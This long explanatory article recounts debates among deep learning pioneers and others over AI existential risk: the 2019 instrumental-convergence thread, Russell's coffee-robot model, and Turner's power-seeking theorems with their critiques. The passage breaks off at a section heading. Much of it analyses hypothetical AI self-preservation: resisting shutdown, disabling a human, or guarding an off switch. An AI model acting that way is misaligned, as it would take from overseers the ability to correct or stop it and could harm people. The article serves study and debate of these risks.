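# Disputes among deep learning pioneers over whether AI safety can wait for future designs

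## The researchers, the exchanges and the question

Deep learning is the method behind almost all of today's artificial intelligence. Engineers link many simple computing units in layers to form a neural network, then use examples to adjust the strength of the links until the network does its task well. In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery gave the 2018 Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computer science, to Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for breakthroughs that had made such networks "a critical component of computing" (ACM, 2019).

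The three no longer agree about where their work leads. Since the autumn of 2019 they and a few colleagues from neighbouring fields have argued in public about the danger from AI far more capable than the AI of the day, and in particular about whether the work of making such AI safe can wait until somebody knows how to build it. They disagree less than an outsider might expect about whether such machines will come at all. LeCun, who worries least, says he has no doubt machines will one day match people in every domain, in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation between him and the Google executive Manyika.

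### Who is arguing

LeCun became known for his work on convolutional networks, which recognise images. He was chief AI scientist at Facebook when he won the award, teaches at New York University, and is now executive chairman of his own company, AMI Labs. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the only one of the three who never took a job with a large technology company. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe AI designs. Hinton, of the University of Toronto, worked at Google until 2023 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

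Most of the other disputants are not deep learning pioneers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, but he is known for his work in the wider field rather than on neural networks. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, wrote the 2019 article with LeCun that started the argument. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes about how machine abilities differ from human understanding. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. Andrew Ng is harder to classify. He co-founded Google's deep learning team and taught the subject to a very large audience, so he counts as a pioneer of its spread, though not of its founding ideas.

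LeCun, Zador, Mitchell and Ng doubt that AI threatens human survival, or consider that fear a distraction. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Tegmark take the threat seriously. Knowledge of neural networks does not explain the split, since Bengio and Hinton disagree with LeCun, and those three have the best claim to that knowledge.

### The terms of the dispute

An objective, or objective function, is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to maximize or minimize. For a route planner, it might be the minutes a journey takes. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, rather than only answering or predicting. A delivery robot that picks its own way through the streets would be an agent, whereas a route planner only suggests a route to a driver. If the robot's objective counts only minutes, the robot has no reason to slow down for a puddle next to a pedestrian,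 because the objective doesn't include keeping the pedestrian dry. Value alignment means making a system's objective match what people want, including what they did not think to write down.

A system's architecture specifies its parts, what each part computes, and how the parts pass information to one another. One of the two architectures that matter here, the large language model (LLM), is a neural network trained to predict text. It is the basis of today's chatbots and most AI agents. An LLM uses the words so far to compute a probability for each possible next word. Its developers then train it further, often by having people rate its answers and adjusting the network so that it produces highly rated answers more often.

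LeCun wants to replace this with an architecture centred on a world model, which predicts what will happen next. As he describes it to Manyika, the model takes the current state of the world and an action the system is considering, and computes the next state. The system can then plan by searching for a sequence of actions that it predicts will produce the outcome people have specified. LeCun says a pure LLM does no such search and simply produces one word after another. He grants that some newer systems search in a primitive way, with the LLM generating many candidate answers and a second network picking the best.

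### Three reasons to wait

The waiting argument is the claim that work on the safety of very capable AI can, or must, wait until the design of such AI is known. It has three forms, and LeCun has put forward all three.

One form of the argument holds that safety work has to wait because there is nothing to study yet. LeCun made this argument in the 2019 Facebook thread, which survives in a repost, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. (Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will share intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.) He wrote that until researchers have at least a hint of a design for autonomous systems of non-trivial intelligence, "we are arguing about the sex of angels", a proverbial phrase for a learned dispute about something no one can observe. He said he knew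 of no good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for its objective in the real world. Researchers had machines that could do this in games and simple simulations, he said, but the learning methods were too inefficient to use elsewhere.

Another form of the argument is that engineers can fix faults as they appear. In the same thread, LeCun pointed out that early jetliners lost wings, and that cars at first had no seat belts and roads had no speed limits. He argued that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective, so the people in charge must be able to change it and must do so whenever a bad effect emerges. He expected this to be easier with machines than with people or companies, because an engineer can rewrite a machine's objective directly, while laws and schooling shape human conduct only from outside. On this view, safety work can wait because most of it will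 happen once the systems are in use.

The remaining form of the argument is that the next design will be safe by construction. LeCun calls his proposal objective-driven AI: a system that can act only by planning towards goals people set, within guardrails. Guardrails are his word for fixed constraints that every action must satisfy, whatever the task. If the dangerous capabilities arrive only with such a design, its builders will settle the question of safety when they build it, and we can learn little about it from the faults of today's LLMs. LeCun is confident that people would stay in charge, and tells Manyika that "we will still be their boss" even if AI systems do research better than scientists do.

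These claims are separate. A person can trust engineers to repair faults once a system is in use without having an opinion about the next architecture, or expect the next architecture to be safe without believing that mistakes with it would do little harm. Bengio took the opposing position in the 2019 thread, writing that "it is not too early to start thinking about these issues."

### The main exchanges

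| Date | Exchange | What the participants argued about |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | Facebook thread: LeCun and Zador against Russell, with Bengio mediating | Whether a machine would protect itself without orders to do so |
| June 2023 | Munk Debate in Toronto: Bengio and Tegmark against LeCun and Mitchell | Whether AI research and development poses an existential threat |
| 2023 | Threads on X: LeCun and Ng against Hinton, Tegmark and others | How large the danger is, and who gains from warnings about it |
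| 2024 | Threads on X: LeCun and his critics | Whether anyone can work on controlling AI that nobody can yet design |
| August 2025 | LeCun and Hinton | What to build into machines so that they treat people well |
| February 2026 | LeCun and Bengio | Whether a safe system should have goals at all |
| September to November 2026 | Separate statements by LeCun, Hinton and Bengio | Whether recent incidents and the pace of progress call for a slowdown |

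### How the positions moved

Bengio at first acted as a mediator. In the 2019 thread, he asked LeCun to respond to Russell, restated each side's case, and conceded points to both. His own view at the time was somewhere in the middle. He was not sure that people could handle machines whose objectives did not match what people wanted, but he thought it reasonable to expect that they would learn to, and he considered such machines "not for tomorrow". He also worried about human beings, and about a single person or company releasing a dangerous system out of greed for power.

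In May 2023, Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, according to Associated Press reporting carried by TRT World. He had also joined a public call for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. He believed that language models already passed the Turing test, at least on the surface, meaning that a person talking to one could not tell it from a human. Bengio had asked for more research on value alignment in 2019, and the main concern he named in May 2023 was still misuse by people, through disinformation and cyberattacks, so this was not a conversion from LeCun's side to Russell's. His estimate of the time left seems to have changed most. His tone has not softened since. CBS News headlined an interview of 24 November 2026 *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

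Hinton took no part in the 2019 thread. He left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak more freely, and told a conference at MIT that he had changed his mind about the reasoning abilities of the systems he had spent his life working on. Here too, the change concerned timing. "Until very recently, I thought this existential crisis was a long way off," he said, adding that he therefore had no regrets about his research. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team (no relation to Melanie Mitchell), complained to the AP that he had not spoken out during his decade of influence at the company, when colleagues were studying harms that language models were already causing.

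In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 he passed on a much nearer date. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, had been telling audiences in Toronto that AI systems could take control from humans. Hinton understood him to mean that this might happen within eighteen months, and called the prospect terrifying. These figures are personal judgements and are hard to reconcile, since in September Christiano himself had given a 15 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control over three years. In an interview that month with *The Guardian*, summarised in Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*, Hinton said that humanity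 might still keep control if governments and companies made a substantial effort, and he asked for a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

LeCun's estimate of the risk has not changed, though his employer has. In 2019 he wrote that people were not at all likely to build an existential threat by accident, and that such threats "have to be explicitly designed as such." *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports from an interview for *Fortune* that, seven years later, he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He worries more about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies would shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out, according to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026).

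By then LeCun had left Meta, Facebook's parent company, after twelve years there, seven of them as chief AI scientist. He founded AMI Labs to build world models because he thinks LLMs are a dead end, as he explained at a conference in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He used the same point against the fear of AI in September, when he told students in Paris that LLMs were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had just called for slower development of the most advanced models. In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun added that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no all-powerful system could appear overnight (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, iNews24).

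His opinion has not changed since 2019, when he was pointing to a design that nobody had, but he now chairs a company that is trying to produce one.

### How good the record is

The 2019 thread survives in a fairly reliable copy. The repost is undated, but another post linked to it on 10 October 2019, so it was made within weeks of the argument. The person who reposted the thread says that he improved the formatting and fixed some typing errors, and he offered to make edits at the request of anyone he quoted. Such changes are unlikely to have altered anyone's reasoning, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on a single word or point of emphasis.

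The record of later exchanges is less complete, because most readers see many of the posts on X through newspapers, which tend to quote the sharpest line and drop the conversation around it. On 22 November 2026, for example, LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating dangers to keep control of the technology. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) prints that post in full, but alongside statements Amodei had made months or years earlier rather than any reply. The same day, LeCun mocked Elon Musk's announcement that superintelligence had arrived, asking why cars still could not fully drive themselves. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) includes three hostile replies to LeCun but does not name who wrote them.

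Repeated quotation can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Articles in several languages, including De Agostini's in Italian and Constantin's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026), take their quotations from Forlini's conversation with LeCun in a New York café, so they count as one statement by LeCun. Some of what he and Hinton said in late 2026 circulates in translation, in French, Italian or Korean reports, which are good evidence of their views but not of their exact words. The 2019 thread and the conversation with Manyika are much more reliable sources for LeCun's reasoning at length.

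## Would a machine protect itself without being told to?

Zador and LeCun published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American* on 26 September 2019, and LeCun posted a link to it on Facebook. They disputed the film plot in which a computer becomes clever enough to want power. They argued that people find this plausible because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two evolved together in our primate ancestors, for whom intelligence was a route to high rank and offspring. But intelligence itself, they argued, is only the ability to gain and use knowledge and skills to pursue a goal, and it no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do.

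Zador and LeCun argued that natural selection built the goals of surviving and reproducing into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems never went through natural selection, so in their view these systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. As evidence that intelligent animals don't necessarily seek dominance, Zador and LeCun cited female Asian elephants, which live in close groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans, which live mostly alone. Males of both species do fight over females, which the two men took as a sign that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

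This reasoning rules out one route to self-preservation, but the Facebook question that started the argument was about another. According to *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, commenter Elliot Olds told LeCun that the people who worry about AI are not thinking of instincts. He argued that a capable machine given the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market will resist shutdown, because it makes no money while off, and will seek power, because power helps it make more. Olds added that he had never seen LeCun address this point.

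The idea was already more than ten years old. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set it out in 2008, in *The Basic AI Drives*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2012 article and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom listed five things that would help an agent reach almost any final goal: staying alive, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and gaining resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains the least obvious of these, keeping its present goals, with Bostrom's stock example of a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. Changing its goal to making as few as possible would probably result in fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives the machine a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom concluded that a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue all five things.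 This is a further claim, because an agent may have a use for something and still not find it worth the effort of getting.

### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell answered Olds's question before LeCun did, using a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP is a mathematical model of choice that specifies the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent in each state, the chance that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward on average.

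In Russell's model, a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that, however small the chance of being switched off, the robot "will necessarily press that button as part of the optimal solution", even though it has no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

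He gave no figures, so these are illustrative. Suppose delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1, the human has a 0.01 chance of switching the robot off, and pressing the button to disable the human carries no penalty. If the robot disables the human, it is certain to deliver the coffee, so its expected reward is 1. If it leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 0.99. The optimal policy is therefore to disable the human. The same is true for any chance p of interference above zero, because leaving the human alone gives an expected reward of only 1 − p.

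The result is also fragile because the advantage is no larger than p. If pressing the button delayed the coffee and lowered the robot's reward by 0.02, the robot would do better to leave the human alone. A penalty of 0.02 for harming people would have the same effect. Whether designers can be relied on to include all the penalties that matter is a separate dispute. The robot in the example is ruthless because its objective includes no penalty for pressing the button and places no value on the human.

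Zador challenged the first of these. He asked who had decided that switching off the human was optimal, and pointed out that people will retaliate unless the robot is all-powerful. If the chance of retaliation is q, and retaliation always stops the robot from getting the coffee, then disabling the human is now worth 1 − q. Leaving the human alone is still worth 0.99, so disabling the human is the better choice only if q is below 0.01.

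| Chance of retaliation (q) | Disable the human | Leave the human alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Russell's model) | 1 | 0.99 | Disable |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.99 | Disable |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Leave alone |

Both men calculated correctly, because they were describing different models. Russell noticed this, and asked sarcastically whether 2 + 2 had stopped being 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Zador replied that a better comparison was a problem with many solutions, such as finding X and Y that add up to 4, and that the killer robot was like the answer X = 642, Y = −638, which is correct but hardly natural. Russell did not respond, and neither man discussed how large p and q would be for a real machine, which would have been the useful argument. The value of q depends on the machine's abilities, since people can catch and punish a clumsy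 robot more easily than one that acts unseen. The threat of retaliation therefore restrains weak machines better than the strong ones the dispute was about.

Zador wrote that killing all humans would almost never be an omnipotent robot's best plan, because it could ensure its survival in infinitely many other ways that work just as well, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell's button had disabled only one person, so Zador was answering a larger claim than Russell had made. Zador did have a point about the word "necessarily". If a forcefield also guarantees the coffee, it is also worth 1, and an optimal robot might use either method.

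But the forcefield example contradicts the article. If the forcefield protects the switch completely and has only a 0.002 chance of provoking retaliation, its value is 0.998, which is higher than the value of attacking the human at q = 0.05 or of doing nothing. A robot with this option hurts nobody but still makes sure that nobody can turn it off. Russell immediately said that this was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. Zador's objection gives the robot a reason not to murder, but it doesn't remove the robot's reason to protect itself.

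### What LeCun said about the drive itself

LeCun already knew the coffee example, which Russell had used against him in a *Vanity Fair* interview, calling LeCun's view "simply and mathematically false". When Bengio asked for a response, LeCun gave five, most of them about safeguards and defensive machines. In the only one about the drive itself, he wrote that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, and you can then turn it off.

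Nobody in the thread answered this point, which is valid but limited. In Russell's model no reward remains after delivery, so the robot gains nothing by staying on. An agent with a small task that ends has a reason to protect itself only until the task is done. But a person might need to stop it before then, for instance if it is about to run over a cat.

Many useful tasks don't end, either. Suppose the robot must bring one coffee a day for a year, and each morning there is a 1 percent chance that the human switches it off for good. If it leaves the human alone, it can expect to deliver about 96 coffees. If it disables the human on the first morning, it delivers 365. The robot now gains about 268 coffees by disabling the human, up from a hundredth of a coffee, and the chance of retaliation needed to deter it rises from 1 percent to about 74 percent. Olds's stock market machine, which is to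 make as much money as possible, has no last day. LeCun's reply supports giving machines short, bounded tasks, but not the general claim that they will have no reason to protect themselves.

He later argued more generally that instrumental goals drive behaviour much less strongly than hard-wired ones, since otherwise nobody could explain why non-social animals such as orangutans do not dominate others. No one answered this either. His argument is partly right. In an MDP, staying on matters only as much as it adds to the expected reward. If it adds only a hundredth of the value of a coffee, a small penalty outweighs it, whereas a hard-wired fear of death would persist whatever the stakes. But if the robot would lose nearly all its expected reward by being off, the instrumental goal influences its behaviour nearly as strongly as the final one.

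Orangutans are poor evidence on this question. Dominance may be of little use to an animal that forages alone, so its absence does not show how strongly orangutans pursue what is useful to them. They may also not plan far enough ahead to consider it. Zador and LeCun themselves say that evolution hard-wired survival into every animal, so no animal can show what a purely instrumental interest in survival would look like. Their article also mentions that male orangutans fight. Orangutans do show that a fairly intelligent creature can exist without trying to rule over others. This counts against the view that intelligence alone produces domination, but Russell had not made that claim.

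LeCun's last argument on the subject was that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous." He explained that engineers train systems in advance to optimize an objective, and the systems then carry out the task without regard to that objective, so they cannot spontaneously deviate from what they have learned. Russell had just written that we can see a fixed objective would be a problem without knowing how a future system will pursue it, and he did not reply in the thread to the point about autonomy. LeCun's description was largely fair in 2019, when systems such as image classifiers did not try to avoid being replaced. But Olds and Russell had made a conditional claim about agents that plan, and the absence of such agents did not settle whether they would protect themselves. LeCun had made an exception for games and simulations, which LLM agents have since greatly enlarged, and researchers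 can now test what these agents do when somebody tries to shut them down.

The remaining dispute was about emotions. Russell said that the dangerous behaviour had nothing to do with them, so it didn't help to say that engineers need not build them in. LeCun replied that Russell was the one missing the point, by arguing that emotions of survival were bound to make machines dangerous, though Russell had not argued this. In the same comment, LeCun said that simple terms in the objective would easily prevent the behaviour, much as manufacturers put brakes in cars. His article with Zador had instead said that machines would lack the drive, not that designers would block it. He also said that he understood instrumental convergence and thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it an objective without safeguards.

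LeCun never refuted Russell's claim that self-preservation can arise without anyone putting it there, and he more or less accepted the logic. But Russell overstated his case when he told *Vanity Fair* that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence. That is false of a machine whose goal is to be switched off. The claim should be limited to most goals, or to the goals that people are likely to give machines.

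### A theorem about most goals

When the article appeared, Alexander Turner of Oregon State University had spent the summer trying to prove such a claim, and he regretted that his proof was not ready. Turner, Smith and colleagues first posted their result, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, in December 2019 and later revised it. They cite Zador and LeCun among the writers who suspect that fears of power-seeking come from treating machines as if they were people. They asked whether the tendency would appear in pure mathematics, where anthropomorphism could not explain it.

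In a small example that shows the main idea, an agent can go left or right. Left leads to an end state, where the agent stays forever, and we can think of this one as shutdown. Right leads to a junction where the agent can choose any of three other end states. The agent cares about its average reward over unlimited time, so only the reward of the final state matters. We don't know what the rewards are, so we treat them as random numbers, drawn independently for each state from the same continuous distribution.

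Each of the four end states is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of them are on the right, so going right is best with probability 3/4. With 99 end states on the right, the probability would be 99/100. In this model, the agent has no fear of shutdown, and shutdown is no worse than any other state. Going right is usually best because it can lead to several end states, while shutdown is only one.

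The general theorem does not need the random draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and a state on the right gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a wide class of MDPs. When one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another set, and the two do not overlap with the rest, at least as many reshufflings of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This is what they mean by "most" reward functions favouring an action.

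They also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Write V\*(s) for the most reward an agent can collect if it starts in state s, with later rewards shrunk by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The power of the state is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s already and the average runs over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes what the agent gets without doing anything, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, which is the average of a single draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. Staying alive is thus a way of seeking power in their sense.

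They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. In the position they chose, moving left takes the player into a ghost and ends the game, while moving in other directions keeps thousands of lasting outcomes within reach. If the rules stay the same but arbitrary rewards replace the score, avoiding the ghost is still best under most of those rewards. For real machines, they concluded that agents that were optimal in this sense "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

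Russell's coffee robot shows that self-preservation can be optimal without an instinct behind it, and the theorem strengthens his argument by showing that this is the usual case in many models. But the theorem supports Zador on another point, because it covers staying on and keeping options open, not killing. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when this kind of power-seeking takes power away from others. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

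Turner later reviewed the Facebook thread and found both sides badly confused, though he agreed with Russell and Bengio more often and thought LeCun and Zador had made some good points. He thought they should have been arguing about how likely power-seeking is to be optimal, or to result from training, given a particular environment and what we believe about the machine's objective. The quarrel over 2 + 2 supports his view, because Russell had fixed both the environment and the objective, Zador had changed the environment, and no one asked how likely either version was. Turner also thought the article had raised one good question, which is why an objective that people choose should have to favour power-seeking.

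### What the theorem leaves out

The paper states several of the limits. The result concerns optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent can see the whole state, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex settings. The shutdown results also apply only to far-sighted agents. In the small case, an agent that cares only about its next reward is as likely to prefer the shutdown state as the junction. "Most" also counts every reshuffling of rewards equally, although designers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that avoids the problem.

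Turner came to have a deeper doubt about what reward does. In an MDP, the reward function defines the goal, and the optimal policy pursues it. In practice, engineers use reward during training. After each attempt, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make whatever produced the reward more likely, but nothing guarantees that the finished network will aim for reward. Turner now thinks it is a mistake to assume that it will, and that his 2019 paper made this mistake in a strong form. LeCun had made a similar point in the thread when he said, in a remark about autonomy that no one took up, that trained systems carry out their task with no regard to the objective.

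Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the result beyond optimal agents, since trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. The argument covers many kinds of decision procedures, including some that choose partly at random, provided they are retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as the reward used in training, redirects them to different outcomes. If more of the possible outcomes require the agent to stay on, more of the settings will produce an agent that stays on. Turner and Tadepalli describe the application to large-scale training of real agents as speculation. The argument also leaves open who chooses the setting, and somebody who knows how could choose one that directs the procedure to a good outcome. By September 2024 Turner had become less pessimistic about the technical problem and attributed most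 of the remaining danger to misuse by people.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that are easily confused: that power is useful for many goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. For example, he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, because he cares about other things too. Only the third claim would show that AI threatens our existence, and he finds that the theorems do not establish it.

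Thorstad also tries to refute the counting argument. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states in the small case, and there are still three end states on the right, going left is now best ten times in thirteen. By the same reasoning used to predict resistance to shutdown, most agents would now enter Dreamland. Thorstad sees two ways to respond. One is to accept the result, which would mean there is an easy fix for dangerous machines. The other is to say that a sensible agent would value the ten states alike because they are so similar, which would mean that counting states was never a good guide to what agents will do.

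This seems to me a serious objection to using the theorem as a forecast. The odds depend on how finely the modeller divides up the world, and no one expects a real objective to assign independent rewards to nearly identical states. The objection doesn't apply to the coffee robot, because its objective is definite and the argument doesn't depend on counting. Its designer would have to make Dreamland worth more than coffee, and then the robot wouldn't fetch coffee.

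Thorstad adds that the agents in these theorems have no moral understanding. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour insulting or mugging an old lady over helping her, because there are more ways to treat her badly, but this is no reason to expect a decent person to mistreat her. The comparison works if machines will have decent values, but Russell's complaint in 2019 was that nobody knew how to ensure this. The argument therefore depends on value alignment, as Bengio had said in the thread.

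A different way of counting gives a less alarming answer, even without designers. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown to us. Turner's model attaches rewards to states, whereas Gallow attaches a degree of satisfaction to each complete way the world could turn out. He then draws Sia's desires at random and asks which choices they would make rational. For a one-off choice between any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act. This doesn't show how likely Sia is to choose either one, so Gallow also works out the likelihoods. He finds that random desires give no better than even odds that she will favour her own survival, more resources, better technology or greater intelligence.

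Gallow does find three weaker tendencies. Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. The last resembles Turner's result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival or power, although the two may coincide in a particular decision. The tendencies can also conflict. In an online exchange about a draft of the paper, a reader argued that most random desires would favour grabbing resources early. Gallow answered that he had no idea which bias would win in that case, because keeping options open also leaves more to chance. He said that critics should object to his method of spreading probabilities over desires, and I think that is right. A uniform spread over every conceivable desire is a reasonable way to represent total ignorance, but we do know that companies build agents to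 do jobs that an agent can only do while it is running.

Gallow contrasts Russell's coffee errand with one of his own. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, she has no use for advanced technology or hoarded resources, since getting them would make you wait. The two examples are compatible, because nobody in the milk example is about to switch Sia off, and removing the threat in the coffee example takes no time. Gallow is questioning the step in Bostrom's argument from "this would be useful to have" to "this is worth pursuing". He points out that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. In Russell's terms, p has to be larger than the cost.

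Other philosophers have criticized particular items on Bostrom's list or the concepts behind it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, which contradicts one of the few items that Gallow's calculation supported. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines what it means for an act to "promote" a goal and concludes that the standard accounts do not yield the dangerous conclusion. None of these criticisms restores the position of the 2019 article. They dispute how general and how strong the tendency is, but leave in place the simple case of an agent that has an unfinished job, expects to be interrupted and can easily prevent it.

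### How many experts know the argument

LeCun rejected the argument after hearing it, but many of his colleagues seem hardly to have come across it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with experience or training in machine learning how well they knew various terms. For "instrumental convergence", 21 percent said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Among academics, the latter figure was 70 percent. The abstract gives 21 percent as the share who "had heard of" the term, but this is an understatement, because at least 37 percent had heard of it and knew something about it.

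The sample is small and lopsided. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. People already interested in safety may have been more willing to answer, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme he took part in. If anything, these biases would make the term look better known than it is.

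Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His data support this only weakly. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about instrumental convergence. LeCun and Zador are counterexamples, since Russell explained the idea to both of them at some length.

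People can also accept the conclusion without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control "will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. This wording differs slightly from Russell's argument, in which the robot protects itself to complete a task, not spontaneously. The professions gave similar answers, with safety researchers averaging 3.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, academics 3.35 and people in industry 3.36. They differed much more on whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", where the ten or so safety researchers averaged 1.29 and the academics 2.93.

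## Can bad objectives be prevented or corrected in time?

The coffee robot shows that a machine can have a reason to resist people who want to stop it. This matters much less if nobody would give a powerful machine such an objective, or if somebody could always change the objective before it did much harm. LeCun spent most of the 2019 thread defending these two possibilities. His case, as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves it across several comments, has six premises:

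1. Designers would not build a very powerful machine without safeguard terms in its objective.
2. If those terms miss something, designers can add new ones when they see the bad behaviour.
3. People have long practice at this, because education and law do the same for human beings, companies and governments.
4. Machines are easier to correct than any of these, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly.
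5. If correction fails, a second machine built only to disable the first will win, given similar computing resources.
6. Even a superintelligent machine needs space and electricity, which leaves it open to physical attack.

LeCun called his list of remedies "escalating", meaning that the later ones matter only if the earlier ones fail. His conclusion therefore holds if any one remedy works, and a critic has to explain how they could all fail in the same case. Suppose there are four remedies and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, all four fail in one case in ten thousand. If a single cause can defeat all four, such as a machine that hides its faults, they may all fail in as many as one case in ten.

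### Would anyone leave the safeguards out?

LeCun wrote that only somebody "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi partly agreed. She asked why anyone would build a coffee robot that could kill people without teaching it that coffee is not worth a life. But she also called value alignment a research challenge.

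Russell replied that people build misaligned machines all the time. In what he calls the standard model of AI, designers choose a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. His example was photo-labelling software that minimizes its total number of errors and so treats every error as equally bad. In 2015 Google's software labelled two Black people, the software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend, as gorillas.

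The example both sides used most came from Facebook, where LeCun worked. He cited it to show that people can change an objective. Facebook, he wrote, had stopped maximizing click-throughs (the number of times users open a link) several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over posts from publishers. Russell replied that the example supported his own argument. He said Facebook had dropped the objective because it was the wrong one, after putting it into a system that was not very intelligent but was very powerful, since it reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun considered the case unremarkable because the company had corrected the bad side effects after they emerged.

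Both men were right, but about different premises. Facebook's capable engineers still gave a powerful system a bad objective, which counts against LeCun's confidence in designers, although the company later replaced that objective, which supports his confidence in correction. But the software that ranked Facebook's posts had no way to resist the change, so the case is weak evidence about machines that could resist. Nobody in the thread asked how much harm the old objective had done before Facebook replaced it, or whether the new one was better. Russell assumed that the platform was still optimizing a fixed objective, within a profit-maximizing company that the public cannot switch off.

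Richard Mallah, another commenter, gave two reasons why designers who are not stupid might leave something out of an objective. There are too many caveats to add each one by hand, and companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have made it safe enough. Bengio's worry about greed also suggests that an intelligent person might leave out a safeguard because doing so is profitable. He pointed out that companies have lied to sell cigarettes and oil, and that a powerful person or company with bad aims is dangerous even without superintelligence.

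### Law, companies and the climate

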